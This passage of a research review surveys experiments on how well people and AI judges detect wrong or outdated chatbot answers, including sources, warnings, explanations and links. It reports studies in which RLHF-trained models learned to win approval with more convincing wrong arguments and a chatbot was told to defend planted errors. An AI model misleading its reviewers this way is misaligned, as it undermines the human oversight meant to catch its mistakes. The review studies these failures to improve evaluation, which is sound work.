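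Developers can avoid relying on reviewers' memory by grading against reference answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that rewarding correct answers instead of approval raised correctness and led to a much smaller increase in evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers. But results from Jiang and colleagues show that reference answers need dates too, and that those for the fastest-changing facts need regular checks. Pletenev and colleagues suggest removing questions whose answers can change from tests. This makes grading fairer, but the tests can no longer detect outdated answers.

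A record of which documents have replaced others serves the same purpose as a dated answer key. Shah and colleagues tested this with internet standards and found that models with a correct record caught nearly every citation of a replaced standard. They then deleted half of the replacements from the record, which left those old standards listed as still in force. The models also had the titles, dates and summaries of both the old standards and their replacements. The table shows how many of the 24 errors affected by the deletions each model caught.

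| Model | With no record | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models caught fewer of these errors with an incomplete record than with no record. Changing the record's wording to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When warned that the record might omit replacements, every model except Gemma caught most of the errors it had missed because of the record. The warning also brought back false alarms about old standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

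## Experiments with reviewers who lack the sources

A few teams have tested how well people, mostly recruited online, recognise wrong answers without an answer key. In the experiments described here, a model either invented the errors or argued for the wrong answer to a question about a text. None of the errors were facts that had gone out of date, so the results apply directly to fabricated claims but only indirectly to outdated ones.

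### Small and large inventions

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed people correct and false answers to the same general-knowledge questions. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and avoided polarising or obscure subjects. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each question: a correct one, one with a minor error and one with a major error. In one case the correct answer gave a colour as white. The minor error changed it to pale violet, and the major error changed it to neon green and added that space agencies guarded the secret. The model wrote these errors on request, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes on its own.

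In January 2024, 419 American adults each judged 18 answers, six of each kind. They rated accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), where 3 meant "unsure". They spent about 13 minutes on the task, or roughly 40 seconds per answer. Nahar and colleagues counted an error as detected only if the participant rated the answer 1 or 2.

About half of the participants saw the answers with no warning. They caught 25% of the minor errors and 48% of the major ones. Someone who picked ratings at random would have caught 40% of each.

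These rates are low, but "unsure" also counted as a miss, so participants may not have believed all of the other 75% of the minor errors. The average rating was 3.3 for minor errors, compared with 4.0 for correct answers and 2.6 for major errors, so participants saw some difference. Across the whole study, they rated 72% of the correct answers as accurate, so the false alarm rate was at most 28%, and lower if they were unsure about some of the rest.

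Two-thirds of the answers were false, and the researchers told participants that the texts came from a machine and might contain hallucinations. People who ask a chatbot everyday questions see a smaller share of errors and have less reason to look for them, so they may catch fewer. But they also choose their own questions and may care more about the answers.

When Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers to be false, 71% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. An outdated claim usually has none of these faults, because it was once correct, so reviewers who look for them may miss it.

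### A warning on every answer

The other participants saw the same answers with a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors caught | 25% | 32% |
| Major errors caught | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning didn't lower people's ratings of correct answers, so it probably made them read more carefully rather than only making them more suspicious. The gain was still modest, and participants with the warning failed to reject about two-thirds of the minor errors. Nahar and colleagues add that their participants were probably better than the general public at telling true from false, and that a warning can't help people who lack the knowledge to use it.

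Every answer carried the same warning, so it didn't help participants tell which answers were wrong. Participants also saw it for only 15 minutes, while someone who has seen such a warning under every answer for a year may no longer notice it. A more specific warning, such as the date when the model's knowledge of a subject ends, might be more helpful for catching outdated claims, but this experiment didn't test one.

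Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before they rated its accuracy. They liked 71% of the correct answers, 52% of those with minor errors and 34% of those with major errors. The warning raised the share of answers they disliked from 27% to 31% but had no measurable effect on likes. A developer who trained a model on feedback like this would therefore reward about half of the answers with minor errors.

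### Confidence, and what a search adds

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with newer models and also asked participants how confident they were in their ratings. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers in August 2024, again to 54 questions from TruthfulQA. The 560 participants, all in the United States, each judged nine answers. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third had to run a search, starting from a query the researchers had typed in, and could explore the results. The table gives the averages on five-point scales.

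| Group | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating, no search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Accuracy rating, fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Accuracy rating, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Confidence, no search results | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
| Confidence, fixed results | 4.09 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Confidence, own search | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

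Without search results, participants rated answers with minor errors only about a third of a point below correct ones. They rated answers with major errors almost a full point lower, but those answers still landed at the middle of the scale. These averages don't show what share of the errors participants caught, because the same average can come from many unsure participants or from a mix of firm acceptances and firm rejections.

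Both kinds of error scored higher than in the 2024 experiment, where the averages without a warning were 3.29 and 2.56. Correct answers scored 3.98 both times. One explanation is that newer models write more believable errors, although Nahar and colleagues thought in 2024 that GPT-4's errors were unlikely to be much more believable than GPT-3.5's. The prompts and participants also differed between the experiments, so the comparison doesn't establish why the scores rose.

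Participants without search results were less confident in their ratings of answers with minor errors (3.53 on a five-point scale) than in their ratings of correct answers (3.91) or answers with major errors (3.74). A reviewer who looks up doubtful answers would therefore find some of the minor errors, but the 0.38-point gap between those answers and correct ones is small. It might disappear for outdated claims, since a reviewer who remembers the old fact has no reason to feel unsure.

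Greater effort didn't help much with subtle errors either. People who said they enjoyed analytical thinking gave lower ratings than other participants to answers with major errors, but about the same ratings to answers with minor ones. They were still more confident throughout.

Search results lowered the ratings of both kinds of error by about the same amount, whether participants ran the search themselves or were shown the results. Only those who ran their own search also rated correct answers higher. Nahar and colleagues checked the results that both groups saw and found that about 91% contained at least one correct answer. Minor errors still received an average rating of about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale. Many participants apparently didn't notice that one detail in the search results differed from the answer.

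A search may help less with outdated claims than with invented ones. Web pages are unlikely to support a colour that a model made up, but searches often return outdated pages, as the HoH tests showed. A participant who saw three old pages that gave the same outdated answer as the model would probably have rated that answer higher than someone with no search results.

Participants who had search results rated the model lower overall (about 3.3, compared with 3.55 without them), probably because they had found more of its mistakes. Nahar and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for developers, who can lose users' goodwill by making errors easier to see.

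### The form of the answer

Two other experiments tested whether the way an answer is presented affects how people judge it. Anderl and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, gave people the same accurate or partly inaccurate information in the form of a chatbot's text, a voice assistant's reply or a static encyclopedia entry. People were better at detecting the inaccuracies in the static entry, both when the sources were labelled ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia and when they had no brand. Trust in Wikipedia therefore can't be the whole explanation.

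Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, had people read a model's explanation of its answer and then estimate how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect how certain the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong, and with outdated facts it often isn't. Elbadry and colleagues found that ordinary measures of a model's uncertainty were hardly better than guessing at separating facts that had changed from facts that hadn't. Wording that accurately expressed the model's confidence could then make an outdated answer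 more convincing.

### Three minutes with a long text

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reviewers miss more errors after a developer trains a model to win approval. The models, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters each, are far weaker than current systems. The experiment is still useful because the same people judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

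The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about texts that average 5,000 tokens. Such a text takes roughly 15 minutes to read at about 240 words a minute. The reviewers had the text on screen but could read only a small part of it, because they had three minutes for the text, the question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument.

Wen and colleagues used 35 reviewers for this task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They started with 45 people and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially those who agreed with the model blindly. They paid reviewers $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each incorrect one. For a second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

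For the reading task, the researchers trained the model separately with two reward models, programs that score each answer in place of human raters. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about the QuALITY texts. The other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers intended this to resemble the reviewers' own checks, since reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

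| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct, but reviewers approved more of them. With the task-specific reward, 58.5% of the reviewers' judgements were mistaken, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The change was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setting, making more mistakes when judging the trained models' answers. Reviewers didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task for both the original and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's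 programs in the programming task.

The reviewers' comments help explain the difference. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, with subtler reasoning errors and more relevant evidence, which was either invented or selectively quoted from the text. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed every test the reviewers wrote. In both tasks, the faults reviewers usually looked for had become less common, but other faults remained.

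Even without such training, a model can give an outdated answer that is just as consistent and well supported. A reviewer who has three minutes and mainly looks for contradictions and weak evidence will probably accept it.

### Why the catch rates are hard to compare

The results from Wen and colleagues may not be directly comparable with those from the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Subtracting Wen and colleagues' acceptance rates from 100% gives catch rates of 59% before training and 35% after training with the task-specific reward, compared with 25% for minor errors in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

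The comparison doesn't work because the two teams scored uncertainty in opposite ways. In the training experiment, reviewers chose a confidence level of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only levels above 50% counted as acceptance, so an unsure reviewer counted as having caught the error. In the experiment with invented facts, an unsure participant counted as having missed it.

Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong answers, reject 30, accept 45 and are unsure about 25. The catch rate is 55% if "unsure" counts as a catch and 30% if it doesn't. The higher figure is more useful when unsure reviewers go on to check the answer, as a doctor might look up a dose, and the lower one is more useful when they repeat the answer anyway.

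### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the training experiment and concluded that much of the effect may come from an unrealistic set-up. Their main objection is that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the text that the question was about. An appendix to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* lists the same inputs for the task-specific reward model. Without the text, a reward model could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

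The model being trained also lacked information, because the code cut each text to at most about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts. By its assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. Without that information, a model can learn to argue better but not to be right more often. When they repeated the training, the model settled on one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

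The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which people find harder to check.

They then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full text to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced LLaMA 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

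Next they kept the newer model but removed the text from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, as in the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly. It doesn't fully explain the original pattern, which seems to also depend on the older model or the way it was prompted.

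The original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate. They argued that real raters don't have time to check long documents either, and that judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the whole text. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper doesn't mention these choices, and that those earlier judges had other aids that the reward model lacked.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it affects the measurements of people less. The reviewers accepted 65% and 70% of the wrong answers they saw after training, whatever made those answers persuasive. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so their rerun doesn't show how people would have judged the improved model. That model was still wrong 28% of the time, and reviewers might have found its wrong answers just as convincing.

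In the disputed design, the reward model never sees the text, so its feedback resembles what a developer would get from raters who lack sources and judge by how the answers sound. The experiment is unconvincing as a picture of good training practice. It is more relevant as an illustration of what can happen when nobody who scores the answers can check them, although it used only small, old models.

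### Judging when information needs a refresh

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied people's judgements about old information directly. They built 1,864 conversations in which an assistant looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. In one type, the user asks for the same information again. Each conversation came in three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The longest gap averaged three months for slow-changing subjects, such as published regulations, and three hours for fast-changing ones, such as share trading.

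Students and paid online workers saw each conversation with all three sets of times. For each gap, they chose whether the assistant should answer from what it had already found or look again, and they could mark either choice as uncertain. At least five people judged each version.

The researchers kept only the versions with a clear preference, 3,016 out of 5,592. One firm vote against the other four judges was enough to exclude a version, so the excluded 46% were not necessarily difficult. Still, people often lacked a shared, confident view of when information had become too old to reuse, even when they could see how much time had passed. None of the 18 models the researchers tested matched the clear human preferences more than 65% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

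This study doesn't provide a catch rate, because the participants never saw a wrong answer that they could accept or reject. They also had times showing exactly how old the information was, which reviewers usually lack, and seeing the three versions side by side drew their attention to its age. Reviewers may have a fair sense of how quickly regulations or share prices change but be unable to use it, because they don't know how old the model's information is.

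### From invented errors to outdated ones

The results for minor errors are more relevant to outdated claims, because an outdated answer often differs from the current one only in a single name, number or rule. The invented minor errors had a similar form, and people without sources missed most of them. Some of the invented errors also contained odd details, such as the violet colour, that an outdated claim would lack. This suggests that people who haven't heard of a change would catch outdated claims no more often than the invented minor errors, and perhaps less often.

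For people who have heard of the change, the opposite may be true, since nobody can know in advance about a detail that a model has just invented. The catch rate for an outdated claim therefore depends on who is reviewing it:

catch rate = (share who know of the change × their rejection rate) + (share who remember only the old fact × their rejection rate) + (share who know neither × their rejection rate)

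Suppose that people who know of the change reject the old answer 90% of the time, those who remember only the old fact reject it 5% of the time, and those who know neither reject it 25% of the time. The 25% is the rate at which people rejected minor inventions, but the other two rates and the shares in the table are made up.

| Type of change | Know of the change | Remember only the old fact | Know neither | Catch rate |
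|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page news | 80% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| A benefit rate that few people follow | 5% | 15% | 80% | 25% |
| A rule that most of the reviewers learned in training | 5% | 75% | 20% | 13% |

The reviewers in the last row are specialists who have missed a recent change, and they do worse than people who know nothing about the subject. How good reviewers look in an experiment would depend on how widely known the changes are, from excellent if all of them were front-page news to poor if all were obscure. An average over both kinds would be hard to apply to any particular office or clinic.

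A useful experiment would therefore have to record what the participants already knew. Nahar and colleagues chose not to ask this because they feared the question would make people think harder about accuracy and hide the effect of the warning. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking after all the ratings were in. They could also give each participant current, outdated and invented answers to different questions, and rotate the versions between participants, as both Nahar experiments did. They could then compare how often people caught outdated and invented claims on the same questions, separately for those who had heard of the change and those who had not.

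## Experiments with reviewers who are given sources or AI help

People who judged answers without sources missed most of the small errors. Giving reviewers documents, or an AI system that finds and checks documents for them, can help, but the results depend on what the reviewer sees. Quotations from relevant pages tended to improve people's judgements, while an AI system's own verdict and reasoning led people to repeat its mistakes. Some experiments used errors that models made on their own and others used planted ones, but none deliberately gave reviewers an outdated document.

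### People and an AI rater on the same sentences

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed of these experiments. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

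They then recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking, to judge the same sentences with the help of web searches. A single rater agreed with the correct label 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received five or six ratings on average, and taking the majority of them raised accuracy to 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority.)

The researchers also built an AI rater by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples of fact-checking written by people. It works in five steps:

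1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects exact quotations from the search results.
4. It explains, with reference to the quotations, whether each claim is accurate.
5. It rates the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

The researchers ran this program 50 times on every sentence, discarded runs with formatting faults and took the most common rating. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this rating as the AI rater's confidence. For example, if 24 of 33 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 73%. The AI rater rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, which was better than the people did, even when they voted.

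Combining the AI's ratings with people's did better still. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority rating otherwise. This rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In a later run, the people judging the uncertain sentences could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its conclusions, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

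### Why people did better on the uncertain sentences

The AI rater did better than the people overall but worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. The table's figures for the other 1,638 sentences are derived from the published ones.

| Sentences | AI rater | People, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| 1,638 with high AI confidence | about 92% | about 82% |

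This is partly because of how the researchers chose the 280 sentences. When a program's runs split almost evenly between two ratings, it is close to guessing, so its accuracy on such sentences was bound to be low. People also found these sentences harder than the rest, but their accuracy fell much less, because they can judge some of the sentences that the program can't. For instance, if a search for a common surname returns pages about two different people, the program might mix them up where a person would see which page to use.

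The accuracy of the combined system depends on both groups of sentences:

combined accuracy = (share kept by the AI × its accuracy on them) + (share sent to people × their accuracy on them)

The AI kept 85.4% of the sentences and the other 14.6% went to people, so the combined figure is 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3%, or 89.3%. The people corrected a net of about 30 sentences, so the gain over the AI alone is only 1.6 percentage points.

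The method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and in this experiment it was a fairly good one. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain may look slightly larger than it would on new sentences. But a range of other thresholds also produced a gain.

About 125 of the AI's confident ratings were wrong, and no person reviewed them. They make up roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the system that scored 91.3%. This matters particularly for outdated claims, because if every page a search finds repeats an old rule, nearly all of the AI's runs will agree that the rule is still in force. The AI rater will then be confident and wrong, and the sentence will never reach a person who might have heard of the change.

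### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested which kinds of AI help were useful to people judging the uncertain sentences. They recruited raters from the same pool, including some who had taken part in the first experiment, and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. The table shows how often a single rater was right, both overall and when the AI's own rating was right or wrong. The 45% figure follows from the others in its row.

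| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's rating was right | AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and ratings | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The AI's reasoning and ratings helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong about nearly 40% of these sentences, the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Quotations alone gave people facts but let them draw their own conclusions. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations were often useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

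Wrong AI verdicts did less harm when they came without supporting material. Raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than the unaided group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Raters who also saw a confidence score, or evidence and reasoning, did worse than the unaided group by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. They may have taken the supporting material as a sign that the answer had already been checked.

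Every group with AI help read warnings that the material could be misleading, but the warnings did not prevent the over-reliance. Offering some raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't prevent it either. Among raters without AI help, the bonus improved accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. With the same bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and ratings still did much worse on those sentences than raters without help.

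These are all accuracy figures. The paper doesn't separate false sentences that people accepted from true ones they rejected, so it doesn't give a catch rate. It also counts a rating of "unsupported" or "disputed" as "inaccurate".

Readers can calculate a catch rate from a later experiment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 American adults to check details that a model had extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. About 30% of the details were wrong because the researchers had asked the model to write plausible errors. For example, one error placed a Scottish study in Alberta. A third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation by another model.

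Participants' accuracy and the share of answers they accepted are enough to calculate how many errors they caught. If 30% of answers are wrong:

catch rate = (accuracy − share of answers accepted + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the participants with explanations, that is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
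| Accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Participants given explanations caught about half as many errors as those given paragraphs, but they rejected almost no correct answers, so the differences in overall accuracy were small enough that they could have been due to chance. A company that measured only accuracy and speed would probably choose the explanations, and its reviewers would then miss 60% of the errors.

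Participants with the three paragraphs seem to have had the opposite problem. When an answer summarised several parts of the article, the paragraphs could omit information needed to confirm it. Irons and colleagues suggest that people then preferred to reject the answer. Participants with the full article were the most accurate on such answers.

The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided because the researchers had told the explaining model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes wrote that an answer was incorrect. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was right. A model that actually checked might have helped them more. But the researchers also excluded people who hardly opened the supporting material, so ordinary users, who can skip it, may catch fewer errors than the table shows.

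Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that a model's explanations let people check claims quickly but led them to accept false claims that the explanations supported. Giving people arguments both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but people then made less use of correct advice. The study had 16 participants in each condition. The later experiments, with more participants and newer models, showed the same trade-off.

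### Links, explanations and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers and often include links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations and links on 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

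| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | Correct answers rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Links | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% |

The catch rates are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer often sounded more likely than the right one. Even with no explanation or links, participants rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

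Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer that had links undid most of the links' benefit, and the catch rate fell from 32% to 23%.

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants rejected 30% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. Most people accepted the answer even when a short calculation would have exposed the error. Outdated answers often contain no such contradiction.

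Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When participants did open one, they rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had links but left them closed. More careful participants may have been more likely to open links, so we can't tell from this difference how much the links themselves helped. Participants often accepted a wrong answer after opening a source, even though Kim and colleagues had found the linked pages to be relevant and mostly accurate. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' search experiment similarly overlooked details in the search results.

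Links can also reassure people who don't read them. When the model's answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Several participants said an answer seemed more credible because it had sources.

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of those the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. The sample is tiny, but participants used a real chatbot and could ask it as many follow-up questions as they liked. When the researchers later suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, participants changed only 3 of 47 answers.

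### What practice changed

Help that benefits beginners may not benefit people with experience. Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment with people from the same pool, many of whom had by then practised this task or similar ones for other teams. Without AI help, a single rater's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones.

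Seeing the AI's search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference for these raters. Seeing its full output, including its reasoning, rating and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. One likely reason is that experienced raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

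Much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may also come from practice rather than from the AI's evidence. To collect enough ratings, the researchers had opened the 91.3% run to people who had taken part before. A single rater with the AI's evidence judged 75.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, barely more than the 74.1% that practised raters later managed without it. In the final round, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw the evidence.

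There is stronger evidence that sending uncertain cases to people helps. Beginners added 1.6 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, and practised raters added 2.6. An organisation copying the method might gain more from training its reviewers than from giving them a more elaborate assistant.

### Doctors who found a citation convincing

Most people in those experiments were not experts in the subjects they judged. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from CORA and the passages it cited. CORA is an assistant that the researchers built to answer from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The physicians marked whether each passage supported CORA's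 answer and could then change their own.

The reviewers' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended strongly on what they thought of the citations.

| Who was right at first | What a good reviewer would do | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
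|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Switch to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| The physician | Keep their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When physicians judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They nearly always resisted its wrong answers when the citations seemed irrelevant, so they were not following CORA blindly. They were checking whether the source backed the claim, as people often advise, and this check failed when the passage was about the right disease but did not establish the answer.

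These numbers are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 35% is wide, from 17% to 53%. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and the researchers didn't control which citations seemed supportive. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see a passage as supportive and to change their minds. The results therefore show that perceived support and deference were correlated, but not that the citations caused the deference. Some of the overall improvement may also have come just from looking at the question a second time.

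### A search engine within reach

Reviewers who distrust an AI's explanation can search for themselves, but they won't necessarily search well. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot and a search engine. One of their tasks was to plan a trip to Copenhagen in 15 minutes. The researchers had planted 20 errors in the chatbot's suggestions, including wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city, and had instructed the chatbot to defend these errors if the user objected. They counted how many errors remained in each person's final plan.

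Participants who left more of the errors in their plans tended to copy whole paragraphs from the chatbot, five or six times a minute, without editing them. Those who left fewer errors copied less, often edited the text after pasting it, and tended to read the task carefully before asking the chatbot anything.

In another task, participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. Some who relied heavily on the chatbot questioned its ranking, but noticing a possible error was not enough, because they took their doubts to the chatbot itself. One wrote that "it convinced me" after they discussed their disagreement with it.

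The share of the 20 errors the researchers planted that remained in the final plans is not a catch rate, because a price that the user never asked about counts the same as one they looked up and corrected. Someone who wrote a short plan could appear careful without having checked anything. The copying habits are also only correlated with the errors, and the time limit may have contributed to both.

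*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports five experiments in which people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. Outdated claims create a different risk, because they may appear on high-quality pages that were correct when written. A university's page on the Chevron doctrine would reassure a reader who has learned to look for reputable sources, even if the university hasn't updated it since 2023.

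### Debate, and judges that cannot see the source

Another proposal is to have two models argue for opposite answers and let a person decide. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version by showing raters one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than without help, though the difference could have been chance. The debate neither misled raters when the AI's rating was wrong nor helped them when it was right. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and many raters may have ignored the arguments because the text was twice as long as in any other condition.

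Earlier debate experiments suited the method better, because the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Jain and colleagues reviewed these experiments and concluded that debate helps in this situation but adds little when the judge has the same information as the debaters. One debater can quote a passage that the other has left out, so the judge can learn about the text without reading it. But debate can expose an outdated claim only if at least one debater knows about the change. If both models finished training before June 2024 and have no search tool, neither can bring up *Loper Bright*, and both will base their arguments on the old law.

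Developers increasingly use models instead of people as judges, and these also do badly without the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three AI judges on text that people had already checked for errors. On one collection they measured balanced accuracy, which combines the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) ÷ 2

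The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where guessing scores 0.5. Access to the source affected scores much more than the choice of judge did, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

One example shows why a better judge doesn't solve the problem. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant answered that the passages it had found did not contain this information. One of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer, which looked suitably cautious, found no fault with it in three attempts. When the judge could see the passages, it caught the error.

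In another test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source could still find 98% of the errors they could find with the whole source. Giving judges a plausible but unrelated document of the same length, instead of no document, raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

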